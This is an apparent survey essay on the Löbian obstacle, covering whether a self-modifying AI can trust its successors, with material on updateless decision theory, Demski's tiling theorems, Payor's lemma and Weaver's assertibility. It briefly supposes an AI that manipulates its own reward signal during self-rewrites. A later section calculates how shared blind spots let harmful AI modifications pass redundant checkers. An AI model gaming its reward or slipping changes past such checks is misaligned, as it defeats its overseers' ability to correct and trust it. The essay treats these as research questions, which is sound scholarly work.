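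The move from "each" to "all" is somewhat suspect because it relies on a rule for combining infinitely many probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues found that a rule of this kind causes problems when probabilities can refer to themselves. Their axioms for finite combinations are safe. When they add a rule for infinite ones, the system stays consistent, but for some property it proves of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that the number has it, and also proves that some number lacks it. They regard this as almost as bad as an inconsistency. A heuristic estimator need not obey all of their axioms, so this doesn't refute the sketch, but anyone who wanted to turn it into a theorem would have to show how the estimator avoids this problem.

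Nobody can check this yet, because the estimator doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good one should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they know of no estimator that has them all. They call their discussion of consistency speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They also expect that a good estimator would assign slightly less than full certainty to its own soundness, and that its answers to some self-referential questions would swing back and forth forever as new arguments came in. That may be the right response to a paradox, but an agent's decision about whether to switch on its successor would then depend on when it stopped considering arguments.

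## Agents that maximize expected utility

Under the usual theory of rational choice, an agent that must act before it has considered every argument compares its options using its current beliefs. It takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Such an agent doesn't prove anything about individual actions. If some agent of this kind provably doesn't interfere with its later selves, the Löbian obstacle starts to look like an artifact of requiring proof.

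An agent that maximizes expected utility would keep its goals, according to a familiar informal argument that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro. The agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it wants to cure malaria, it expects less progress against malaria after rewriting itself to want something else, so it doesn't make the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that designers need not add a penalty for self-modification to get this result. This is convenient because it would be hard to write a penalty that spared all useful modifications, such as one that does the same calculations faster, and no others.

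This explains why an agent would want its successor to share its goals, but it doesn't help with the Löbian obstacle, which concerns the successor's reasoning.

### Why new evidence makes delegation harder

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not think expected utilities could simply replace proofs. Nothing learned later overturns a proof, so a verifier can check it and ignore everything else the suggester knows.

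The probability of a conclusion depends on all the evidence. A plan may be 95% likely to be safe given an engineer's report, but 40% likely once we learn that the engineer sells the parts. A verifier that sees only the argument for the plan can't tell whether something relevant is missing. It also can't use a clever suggester that it doesn't trust, since the suggester could flip a coin a thousand times and truthfully report only a hundred of the heads. To prevent this, the verifier would need to know what the suggester knows and think it through again, which would remove the division of labor that made the proof-gated design attractive.

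An agent can still delegate to a successor that it trusts. Suppose plan A is worth 12 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, so 9 on average, and plan B is worth 6 for certain. An agent that must choose now picks A. If its successor will find out what A is worth before choosing, leaving the choice to the successor is worth 10.5, because the successor takes A when it is worth 12 and B when it isn't. One time in four the successor will pick B, which looks worse today, and allowing this raises the agent's expected utility. But the figure of 10.5 assumes that the successor will draw the right conclusion from what it finds, and a tiling theorem for expected-utility agents has to justify that assumption.

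*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* set out conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer would tile. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. The paper's author thought the proof might well have serious problems and invited readers to look for flaws in it.

### Updateless decision theory

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition is relative to a list of available modifications. A proof-based agent needs a positive reason to accept its successor, whereas under this definition an agent leaves its later self unchanged unless it finds a modification it prefers.

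Many agents fail even this test, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that follows either of the two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, would refuse at that point. Before the flip, it would therefore prefer to modify its later self to pay. As the Alignment Forum's *updateless decision theory* points out, such inconsistencies give an AI an incentive to modify itself.

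Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to take the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. It calculates expected utility from its prior, the beliefs it started with, and so it pays Omega. There are two versions. UDT 1.0 picks the best response to one observation at a time:

π(o) = the action a that maximizes E[u | π(o) = a]

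Here o is the observation, π(o) is the agent's response to it, u is utility, and E is the expectation under the prior. UDT 1.1 instead picks a whole policy, which is a table with an action for every possible observation.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 choose differently in a game with two buttons. The agent presses red or green, forgets which, is told that this is its second turn, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. Suppose the agent's prior gives an 80% chance that its other press is red. UDT 1.0 then calculates an expected value of $2 for green and $4 for red, so it presses red. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green twice.

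### Two theorems that come too easily

Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. In a fair problem, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself, there is another in which it only pretends to, and later chooses the actions that the new wiring would have caused. The two policies look the same from the outside, so they have the same value in a fair world.

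The theorem is sound, but its authors find it unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent settles its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust. The Vingean principle concerns trust in choices that the agent hasn't yet worked out. Nobody could build a powerful agent the UDT 1.1 way, any more than a chess player could settle the reply to every possible position before the game.

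UDT 1.0 works out each decision afresh. It is vulnerable to the red-button trap, where a better policy is available but no single step toward it looks like an improvement. The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered alone. Tiling follows from this assumption and fairness in a few lines. Demski and colleagues also criticize this theorem. They write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and that the argument makes no use of how it decides.

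### Trusting a decision rule

The third theorem does use facts about how the agent decides. Consider a delivery robot that packs either a heavy or a light load in the morning. In the afternoon it takes either the road or the bridge, without checking what it packed. Its prior gives these expected utilities:

| | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 8 | 3 |
| Light load | 6 | 7 |

While packing, the robot can also weld its steering so that it has to take a particular route later. The theorem implies that it never strictly prefers to do so. The proof starts with the value of an arbitrary modification and shows, through a series of comparisons, that it is no greater than the value of leaving the steering alone. An example of a poor modification is packing the heavy load and welding the steering toward the bridge.

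1. *Fine-grained fairness* says that a modification is worth exactly as much as the same outward action together with the forced action done freely. So this weld is worth what "heavy load, then bridge" is worth, which is 3. The comparison makes sense because of a second assumption, *limited self-modification*: each modification fixes exactly one other decision, and can't force a further modification.
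2. If the robot is going to take the bridge, its best load is the light one, worth 7. This step needs no assumption.
3. If it can choose the route as well, the best pair is the heavy load and the road, worth 8. This needs no assumption either.
4. So far each route has had a name. Now replace "I take the road" with the description "I take whichever route belongs to the best pair". *Faith in joint argmax* says that the best load combined with this description is worth at least as much as the best pair itself, so at least 8. ("Argmax" is the mathematician's word for the option that maximizes something.)
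5. In the afternoon the robot won't actually compare pairs. It will use UDT 1.0, which compares the routes alone and averages over the loads it might have packed. *Action coordination* says that the robot is certain the two calculations pick the same route. If the prior makes the loads equally likely, the road averages 7 and the bridge 5, so both calculations pick the road.
6. *Knowledge of the decision procedure* says that the robot is certain it will take whatever route UDT 1.0 selects. The condition "if I take the route that UDT 1.0 selects" therefore tells it nothing new and can go. What remains is the value of packing the best load with the steering untouched, and this is at least 8.

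No weld is worth more than 8, so the robot has no reason to weld. But packing the heavy load and welding the steering toward the road is also worth 8, and the theorem allows the robot to break the tie either way.

Action coordination does not always hold. If the prior made the light load more than five times as likely as the heavy one, the afternoon calculation would pick the bridge, and the robot would have a good reason to weld. Still, action coordination is a weaker condition than the one in an earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix. The earlier version requires that learning the load never change which route is best, and this robot fails that condition because the bridge is better for a light load.

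The result respects the Vingean principle in one important way, because the robot needs to know which rule it will use but not which route it will take. It trusts its afternoon self because of how that self decides, a basis for trust that the second theorem lacked.

But the theorem covers only very simple modifications, each of which overwrites a single later decision with a specific action. Installing a better route planner would change thousands of a robot's decisions in ways the robot couldn't list beforehand, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Like the tiling theorem for logical inductors, it compares the agent's later judgment only with fixed instructions, not with a successor's better judgment. Demski and colleagues call the restrictions severe and expect to weaken them a good deal. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself forever can't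 observe all the consequences in any finite time.

### Knowing how good the next move will be

Most of the weight rests on faith in joint argmax. Written out for the robot, it says:

max over loads of E[u | load, route = R*] ≥ max over loads and routes of E[u | load, route]

R* stands for the description "the route in the best pair", which the robot may not yet have worked out. Suppose it is only 90% confident that R* is the road. (It could finish a calculation with four numbers, but this example stands in for one too long to finish by noon.) The heavy load is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, and the light load is worth less. The left side is 7.5 and the right side is 8, so the assumption fails. The robot prefers to pack the heavy load and weld the steering toward the road, which is worth 8. The weld is pointless because the afternoon calculation would have picked the road anyway, but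 in the morning the robot is only 90% confident that it will.

Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A strong player in a difficult position may expect to find a good move, but faith in joint argmax requires the player's estimate to be at least as high as it would be after finding and evaluating the best move. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must already know how much its later action will be worth, even though it needn't predict the action.

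The robot may also greatly overrate its afternoon self. The inequality doesn't rule this out, so the robot would leave the steering alone even if its afternoon self were a poor driver. Tiling in this sense is about stability, and an overconfident agent tiles at least as easily as one whose confidence is deserved. The procrastinating agent in the first section also readily trusted its later self.

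### The old obstacle or a different one

There is a good case that needing faith in joint argmax is the Löbian obstacle again. The proof-gated agent lacked the step from "proved" to "true". In the third theorem, the agent knows that its later self will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, but it needs faith in joint argmax to conclude that the selection will be good. Both steps endorse whatever a way of reasoning produces, before the agent has seen the results. Without that endorsement, both agents trust a perfectly reliable successor too little.

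The proof also relies heavily on self-reference. It nests expectations inside one another, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this self-reference as a weakness. The workshop theorem of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász would provide a consistent framework for such expressions, but no computer can run it.

Löb's theorem shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can have the soundness schema. Nobody has proved a similar result for faith in joint argmax. The robot fell short because it hadn't finished a calculation, which is an ordinary limitation and not a paradox. A fast enough computer might remove that limitation, but the chocolate-game programs faced the obstacle even though they could consult an oracle for everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

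That conclusion is premature, because an agent that has finished every calculation knows which action it will take and then has trouble evaluating the others. If it knows it won't take the bridge, for example, supposing that it does contradicts something it is certain of. UDT 1.0 avoids this problem only while the agent doesn't know its own policy. So the theorem describes an agent that knows the value of its later choice but not the choice itself, and more computing power doesn't produce that combination.

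A better reason to think the difficulties differ is that this one comes in degrees. The robot that was 90% sure of its later route missed the required value by 0.5, and a robot that was 99% sure would miss it by 0.05. A system that proves the soundness schema for its own proofs is inconsistent, and inconsistency does not come in degrees. If an agent that slightly doubts its later choices has only a slight preference for self-modification, it may be stable enough for many purposes.

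### When the error is small

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* develops this idea. The note is unsigned and undated, but its most recent reference is a manuscript that Demski dated September 2025. Its first result is easy to check. If the left side of the faith inequality falls short by at most ε, then no modification is better than the best unmodified action by more than ε. The proof uses faith only once, and the later steps are exact equalities, so they leave the shortfall unchanged. In the robot's case ε is 0.5, and the weld toward the road reaches that limit exactly, since it is worth 8 and the best unmodified action is worth 7.5.

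The note then examines whether learning can make the error disappear, using a model of a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. The agent repeatedly faces the same decisions. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended option with the reward it should yield, and the agent judges the hypothesis by whether the actual rewards keep up with the predicted ones. Under the note's conditions, the average gap between the best pair of actions and the pair the agent chooses shrinks to zero. The assumptions of action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure can also be slightly false, in which case their errors add to the total.

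An average that goes to zero guarantees little about any particular round. An agent that made a bad choice in every round with a square number (1, 4, 9 and so on) would make a thousand bad choices in the first million rounds, or 0.1%, and that percentage would keep falling. The gaps between bad choices would keep growing, but the bad choices would never stop. Like the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, the result gives no guarantee for a single irreversible decision.

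The later theorems also need structural conditions. In the main version, what the agent does at one decision must carry no information about what it does at the other. The note gives an example where this condition fails. One action pays 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other decision, and a second action pays 0.8 or 0.1, so the first is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that the first action goes together with the low payoff and the second with the high one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and takes the second action. The condition is awkward for UDT because copies of one program usually act alike, and much of the theory's appeal is how it handles such cases.

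There are two ways around the condition in the note. One is to restrict the result to situations where the action the agent takes is already the best one to pair with anything it might do at the other decision. The resulting policy is stable but may be mediocre. The other is to have the agent commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, at a rate that falls toward zero. The agent never has to make an irreversible modification, because it can learn what a weld would be worth by choosing to drive the same route. But it does have to drive the heavy load over the bridge repeatedly. If the bridge can collapse, it might do so on the first attempt, which would prevent further attempts and violate the proof's assumption that each combination keeps the same average reward.

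The claim to have removed omniscience also depends on unfinished work. The proofs assume extra coherence conditions on a logical inductor, for instance that an agent which believes a general claim should also believe its instances. Demski and colleagues had suggested these conditions and conjectured that some version of them would be enough. Each modification still fixes only one decision of an agent whose beliefs remain the same. The note leaves open how an agent should evaluate a successor that runs its own inductor and so has a separate set of beliefs.

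### A prior that has not had time to think

UDT has a further problem when calculations take time. It acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. An agent that stuck to commitments based on such a prior would be stable but make poor decisions.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to use the results of its thinking whenever that benefits it, as UDT already does with ordinary evidence. In their example, Omega plays counterfactual mugging as before, but with a biased coin, and first shows the agent some practice flips from which it can estimate the bias. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would do after seeing those particular flips, UDT 1.1 uses the estimate and pays unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead adds up how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice flips it might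 have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the flips and always pays. UDT 1.1 therefore learns from the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes it into account.

Nobody has yet built a logical inductor that treats its own thinking this way. One can list what an agent might observe, but thinking changes the agent's entire state of belief, and a sentence describing that whole state is much larger than any sentence to which the inductor currently assigns a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has modified logical induction to deal with the size problem, but the rest remains conjecture.

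In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski defends UDT but counts its need for a prior among its real drawbacks. The rival theories need only the agent's present beliefs, while UDT also needs a prior to start from, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior should be or which mathematical truths it should already include.

### What Demski gave up and what he kept

Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, that their solutions look much less suspicious, and that maximizing expected value describes agents better. His view is informed by years of work on the problem, but it is limited evidence that the obstacle is an artifact, because the theorem he could cite covers only single, fixed edits and requires the agent to know the value of choices it hasn't made.

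According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, his first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its own processor by driving into a river, and it answers Yudkowsky's old complaint about solutions that treat "modify self" as a special kind of act. Demski considers the second paper's approach an incremental improvement. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), he credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who suggested after one of Demski's talks that instances of UDT might communicate with each other.

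He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation. For example, two copies of a program might read each other's code and each cooperate if and only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let C be the sentence "this program cooperates". If C is provable, both copies find the proof and cooperate, so the system proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, the same result that kept a proof-gated agent from approving its own copy, the system then proves C, and both copies cooperate.

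Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem in this role with Payor's lemma, which is named after the James Payor of the chocolate bots. It says that if a system proves □(□S → S) → S, then it proves S. The proof is short:

1. S implies □S → S, as a matter of plain logic. So if S is provable, □S → S is provable too: □S → □(□S → S).
2. Together with the hypothesis, this gives □S → S.
3. The system has now proved □S → S, so it also proves □(□S → S).
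4. By the hypothesis again, S.

Payor's route requires neither a sentence that refers to itself nor the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. Only the probabilistic version of that rule needed a margin for imprecise self-knowledge, so a reasoner that knows its own credences only roughly might find this route easier. It would still have to track the small doubts that add up whenever it combines two uncertain claims.

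Demski has recently stopped trying to perfect decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring program, describes a model in which one logical inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for the progress of AI. Both update on what they learn in the ordinary way. The third theorem does little to answer the question of when one should trust the other, because its agent already knows that its later self will apply the same rule to the same prior.

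## Trusting a successor as people trust colleagues and institutions

People trust their colleagues even though they seldom know what rules those colleagues reason by. An engineer uses a theorem from a textbook without reading the proof. Someone who sets an alarm for six o'clock expects the person who wakes up to have roughly the same plans. Neither has proved that the person they rely on reasons soundly, or that they do themselves. If an AI could trust its successor in this way, the Löbian obstacle would affect only unusual agents that refuse to trust a successor without such a proof.

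### The argument from evolution

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued from this observation that nobody needs to take special precautions against Löbian problems. Natural and cultural evolution produced reasoners who don't stumble over them, probably by fairly simple search, without sophisticated mathematics. By analogy, he argued, AI developers will also end up with such reasoners. He added that humanity, taken as a single entity, has successfully modified its own ways of thinking very many times.

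One of Beckstead's examples was a person who forecasts the weather with a computer. If the person and the computer count as one reasoner, that reasoner modifies itself when the person rewrites part of the program to get better forecasts, and Löb's theorem never comes up. The theorem also doesn't come up when someone adopts a new mental habit, such as using Bayes' rule explicitly in certain situations. Beckstead suspected that the obstacle matters only to an agent trying to show that one set of basic standards of reasoning is better than another. He doubted that an agent whose standards were already decent could ever show this.

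Steinhardt, who also argued from program verification, thought Gödel's and Löb's theorems were an odd place to start because human reasoning is so far from running into them. People predict their own behavior reasonably well without proofs, and he had seen no argument that AI should be different. Fallenstein asked whether he meant that some kind of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic would probably be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said, with some hedging, that this was essentially right.

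Institutions change themselves too. The commenter who had offered the Chinese economy as a model of a self-improving AI thought the economy had been pursuing growth more and more reliably. Another commenter gave the less comforting example of companies, which do a great deal for human happiness but whose aims plainly aren't always the same as everyone else's.

### Doing something without a theory of it

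Christiano replied that Beckstead's argument would also have discouraged the first logicians from formalizing deduction, since evolution had already made people who reason well without a formal system. Yet formal logic turned out to be very useful.

Beckstead thought the comparison misstated his claim. He was arguing that AI developers would get past the obstacle somehow, not that they would do it the way humans do or that formal work couldn't help. He would not have objected to a logician who hoped to speed up the invention of thinking machines, though he might have objected to one who expected the machines to fail because nobody else would get the logic right.

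Beckstead seems right on this narrow point, since machines too may acquire an ability that nobody can explain. But Christiano also worried that people might build a powerful AI without understanding why it behaves as it does, just as they might develop neural networks by trial and error without knowing what a probability is. Such an AI might trust its successors readily, and nobody could say whether it should. That is a good reason to want a formal account of self-trust, but it isn't evidence that an AI developed without one would be unable to approve a successor.

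### Reading one's own source code

Yudkowsky answered that humans have never attempted self-modification, by which he meant deliberately editing one's own low-level algorithms, not things like changing one's diet to think better. If humans looked at their own source code, he wrote, they wouldn't notice a Löbian obstacle; they would say "What?" Humans don't know exactly when they will believe something, and nobody knows what would happen if they started editing individual neural circuits.

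Beckstead asked why the trouble should begin only with low-level edits. A theorem about idealized machines gives part of an answer. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, considers machines that know arithmetic, draw every logical consequence of what they know, and can reflect on their own knowledge. The machines are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true. Timothy Carlson had shown that such a machine can know that it is truthful if it knows only that it runs on some program, but not which one. Alexander constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it runs on, but this machine can't know that it is truthful.

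A machine that knows its own program can translate "I know S" into "this program outputs S", which is a statement of arithmetic. If it also knew that whatever it knows is true, it would have the soundness schema for its own program, and Löb's theorem would apply. This conflict doesn't arise for a machine that doesn't know which program it is, because it can't make the translation.

People are more like Carlson's machine, so Yudkowsky was right that their ignorance of their own workings makes a difference. An AI that can read its own code does not share that ignorance. Alexander also describes groups of machines that all know one another's programs. These groups are more like a chain of command than a group of colleagues, because the machines are ranked and each knows that those below it are truthful.

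However, these results are about perfect knowledge. People are rarely certain of their own judgment and are often wrong about it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the small margins in Christiano's work on probability might remove the obstacle. The theorem explains how ignorance of one's code can make self-trust consistent, but it doesn't imply that an AI with ordinary, fallible confidence in itself would have to give up that confidence after reading its code.

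### How reliable evolution had to be

Fallenstein's reply, that evolution made people able to plan without making them extremely reliable, doesn't depend on whether anyone can read source code.

People have never had to keep their goals while redesigning their own minds. In her MIRI interview, Fallenstein points out that the changes people can make to themselves today don't alter the brain's design, and are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, greatly changed how he handled evidence when he went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept the same core learning algorithms.

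People's values change even without a new brain. In Fallenstein's example, someone may become a committed environmentalist or stop being one, but people don't tend to decide that morality requires all everyday tools to be triangular. A change to the underlying architecture could have results that strange. In reply to Beckstead, a commenter added that many people of earlier ages would find their modern descendants monstrous. Even if the descendants improved, this history offers little comfort to someone who wants the last version of an AI to have the goals of the first. Evolution shows that reasoners can go on trusting their successors for a long time, but that trust may be misplaced.

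Fallenstein also gave Steinhardt a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of his brain tries to become superintelligent by editing itself and wants to keep its values. She expected the emulation either to lose its values or to work out how sure it had to be of each edit and then refuse most of them. Her prediction depends heavily on how many edits the emulation would need.

Wei Dai found a weak point in Fallenstein's position. Fallenstein believed that humans have no built-in solution to the obstacle, yet can build an AI that has one and shares their values. If so, a reasoner without a solution can produce a trustworthy successor that has one. Dai therefore asked why people shouldn't build an AI without a solution and let it find one while it designs the next generation.

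She answered that the first AI would probably be no better at AI research than the people who built it. It too might need years to find a solution, and adding one to a finished design would probably be harder than including it from the start. Its designers would also have to do without the most straightforward use of mathematical logic in its reasoning about successors. These are drawbacks of waiting, but they don't make it impossible. Fallenstein's own plan relies on at least one handover, from humans to an AI, in which the reasoner handing over has no solution to the obstacle.

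She did describe one way waiting could go wrong. Suppose each rewrite carries some chance that the AI will start manipulating its own reward signal instead of pursuing its goals. Its operators might repair it every 50,000 rewrites or so, until it solves the problem itself. From then on it would keep whatever values it happened to have at that moment.

### The thesis advisor's theorem

An agent may want to rely on another reasoner without handing over control. Suppose an AI that reasons in Peano arithmetic comes across an automated theorem prover that uses the same system and displays a lemma only when it has found a proof. The prover displays a lemma the AI could use. Without seeing the proof, the AI can establish only that the lemma is provable, and by Löb's theorem that isn't enough to justify using it.

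Fallenstein told a parable at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 to show that there is some sense in this, though it looks like pointless pedantry. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem that she heard from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and states a theorem only after checking it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on forever, in a world where human history has no beginning. Everyone in the chain has a proof of sorts, namely that a perfectly reliable person proved the theorem, but nobody has ever proved it directly.

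One reader was willing to accept the theorem anyway, because over an infinite history somebody would have noticed if it were false. Another replied that the advisors stand for deterministic programs, which can't depart from their routine to question a result. Fallenstein defended the infinite past by pointing out that ordinary mathematics can describe such a world. If a proof system accepted the mathematician's reasoning, one could turn the story into a proof that 0 = 1.

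Fallenstein concluded that something must decrease as one goes back along the chain, reaching zero at a person who has proved the theorem directly. The strength of the formal system could decrease, as in the tower of ever stronger systems, but then every link loses some mathematical ability. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested an alternative that loses less. The AI may take an action if it has proved that the action is safe, or proved that this is provable, or proved that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. The AI can use another prover's lemma if the prover displays it with the number of layers, but not if the prover leaves the number out. A prover that takes a lemma from another prover's display, where the number was 1,584, must display at least 1,585, so anyone who follows the numbers down will reach a direct proof.

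Human mathematicians rely on each other's results without counting layers, and one reader suggested that an AI should do roughly the same, attaching a probability to each result it imports. The claim weakens as the chain grows, until someone who needs the result badly enough asks for the proof. If this happens about once every N links, the people who receive the proof become new authorities on the theorem.

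This works well in the parable. If each link preserves 99% of the support for the theorem, about 37% is left after 100 links, and an endless chain correctly gives no support. If every tenth mathematician also asks for the proof, then for a real theorem nobody is more than ten links from someone who has seen it, and the support never falls below about 90%. For the theorem in the parable, the first person to ask finds out that there is no proof to see.

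The method works because someone can produce a proof when asked, but a predecessor cannot get proofs today for decisions its successor has yet to make.

The chain can also run through a single agent over time, when it relies on its past self as it would on a colleague. Another reader imagined an AI that finds a note on its hard drive that a proof of X exists. It believes X on Saturday because it believed X on Friday, and it believed X on Friday because it had believed X on Thursday. But someone else might have put the note there, and might just as easily have written that 2 + 2 = 5. A complete record of the reasoning wouldn't save the AI any work, because checking it takes as long as doing the reasoning again.

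### Permission to think and permission to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows in advance that the proof will be correct, but must still check every line before acting. M has the same problem with its own reasoning when it can show that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long to write out.

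The designers could simply let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Weaver gives two cases that this doesn't cover.

1. M proves that, for every number n, the sentence A(n) is provable. It may still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n.
2. M proves "either A is true or A is provable", without being able to prove either half.

In both cases M seems to have every reason to act. Weaver's solution is to add the notion of assertibility to M's language. A sentence A is *assertible*, written W(A), if there is a perfect rational justification for it. M may infer W(A) from A, but Weaver leaves out the axiom that would let M infer A from W(A). For sentences about assertibility, he also gives up the classical rule that either a sentence or its negation holds.

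With these rules, M's system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system never proves that its theorems are *true*. The designers then add a rule that if A would permit an action, so does W(A). When the assistant reports a proof of A, M derives W(A) and takes the action.

Assertibility also resolves the two remaining cases. If each A(n) is provable, then each is assertible, and Weaver's axioms let M conclude that "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible. If A is either true or provable, it is assertible in either case. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never derives W(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A. As with Payor's chocolate bots, the designers build their belief in the system's soundness into the rule for action, and the system doesn't have to prove that it is sound.

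So far the assistant has only reported results. If a second agent could act, M would again have to approve all of that agent's judgments at once. To avoid this, Weaver first proposes that the second agent only prove theorems, while M decides what to do with them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

"If one insists on allowing the second agent to act", Weaver writes, the problem becomes much harder. In his solution, each agent must prove before acting that its action will achieve the goal, but with a certain number of layers of assertibility around "the goal is achieved". The first agent's number is κ1, the second's is κ2, and so on. Each number is one less than the number before it, which lets every agent approve the next. If κ1 were an ordinary number such as 1,000, the layers would run out after 1,000 handovers. Weaver gives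 the numbers no definite values and requires only that κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on without end. These requirements are consistent because any finite number of them can hold together.

Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that this is nonstandard. He finds two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff similarly nonstandard. They also give an endless line of agents whose proof strength never falls below a chosen level. He thinks this nonstandardness is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem, as cousin_it and Payor later did.

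Thinking differs from acting much as asking a lawyer for advice differs from giving the lawyer power of attorney. The distinction is useful as long as M understands the question it asks the assistant. If A is "this bridge will hold ten tons", an assistant that proves A answers a question M knew it wanted answered. But if M also relies on the assistant to decide which questions matter, the assistant is doing much of the acting, whatever its formal powers.

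### What people's trust rests on

Trust in a colleague usually rests on more than a belief that the colleague reasons well. The colleague has a track record, and other people check the work. Most mistakes are tolerable, and people can usually stop relying on someone who makes too many. A successor can lack any of these supports, and which ones it lacks depends on whether it is a copy or a much more capable agent.

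A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement compared self-modification to taking drugs. People learned that coffee is fine and crack isn't largely by watching what happened to users. That method doesn't work for a drug nobody has taken. A copy has one advantage over a colleague, which is that it inherits the original's whole track record. But that record can't reveal a flaw that the original has never had occasion to show. A much more capable successor has no track record on the tasks its predecessor needs it for. As Fallenstein observed, the predecessor also can't simulate how a far more powerful successor will behave unless it already has comparable resources.

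How much a second checker helps depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. Suppose two programs examine proposed changes to an AI, and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the second program catches 99% of what the first missed, and one harmful change in 10,000 gets past both. If the second program is an exact copy of the first, it misses the same changes, and one in 100 still gets through.

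Most real pairs of checkers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all of them have, and the rest are independent. Out of a million harmful changes, the following numbers would get through:

| | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent errors | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| A tenth of misses in common | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,001 |
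| All misses in common | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle row, every checker misses the same 1,000 changes, so adding checkers can never bring the total missed below 1,000. The second checker catches nearly all the other changes that the first misses, which leaves almost nothing for further checkers to catch. Even with this small overlap, two checkers miss nearly eleven times as many changes as two independent ones would.

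Copies can still catch some errors. If a cosmic ray corrupts one computer's memory, a copy on another computer will probably get the right answer. But copies can't catch mistakes in the design they share, such as an unsound formal system. If T is unsound, a million agents that reason in T will all accept the same false theorem, so their agreement is no evidence that T is sound.

Independence also matters in a purely logical setting. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves that a line of truthful AIs can't go on forever if each AI creates the next and knows the new AI's code and that it is truthful. He measures an AI by the size of the infinite ordinals it can recognize, and shows that this measure falls with every generation. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the line must end, as the tower of formal systems did. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical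 knowing agent* (2019) had already used the same fact about ordinals to argue that runaway self-improvement is not inevitable.

Alexander finds a loophole in which two AIs each write part of their successor's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole program, so the theorem doesn't apply, but if they trust each other they can both trust the successor. He compares this to Darwin's view that no organism can fertilize itself forever without an occasional cross. The advantage is limited if a single AI created both AIs. That ancestor could work out the successor's code from their code, and if it could also infer that the successor is truthful, the successor would again have to rank below it.

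The loophole is an odd basis for trust. Engineers generally trust a component more after reading its code, but here secrecy keeps the theorem from applying. The two AIs also need some initial reason to trust each other, which Alexander assumes. Still, people do work this way. Coauthors of a large paper often can't follow one another's sections, yet they put their names on the whole paper.

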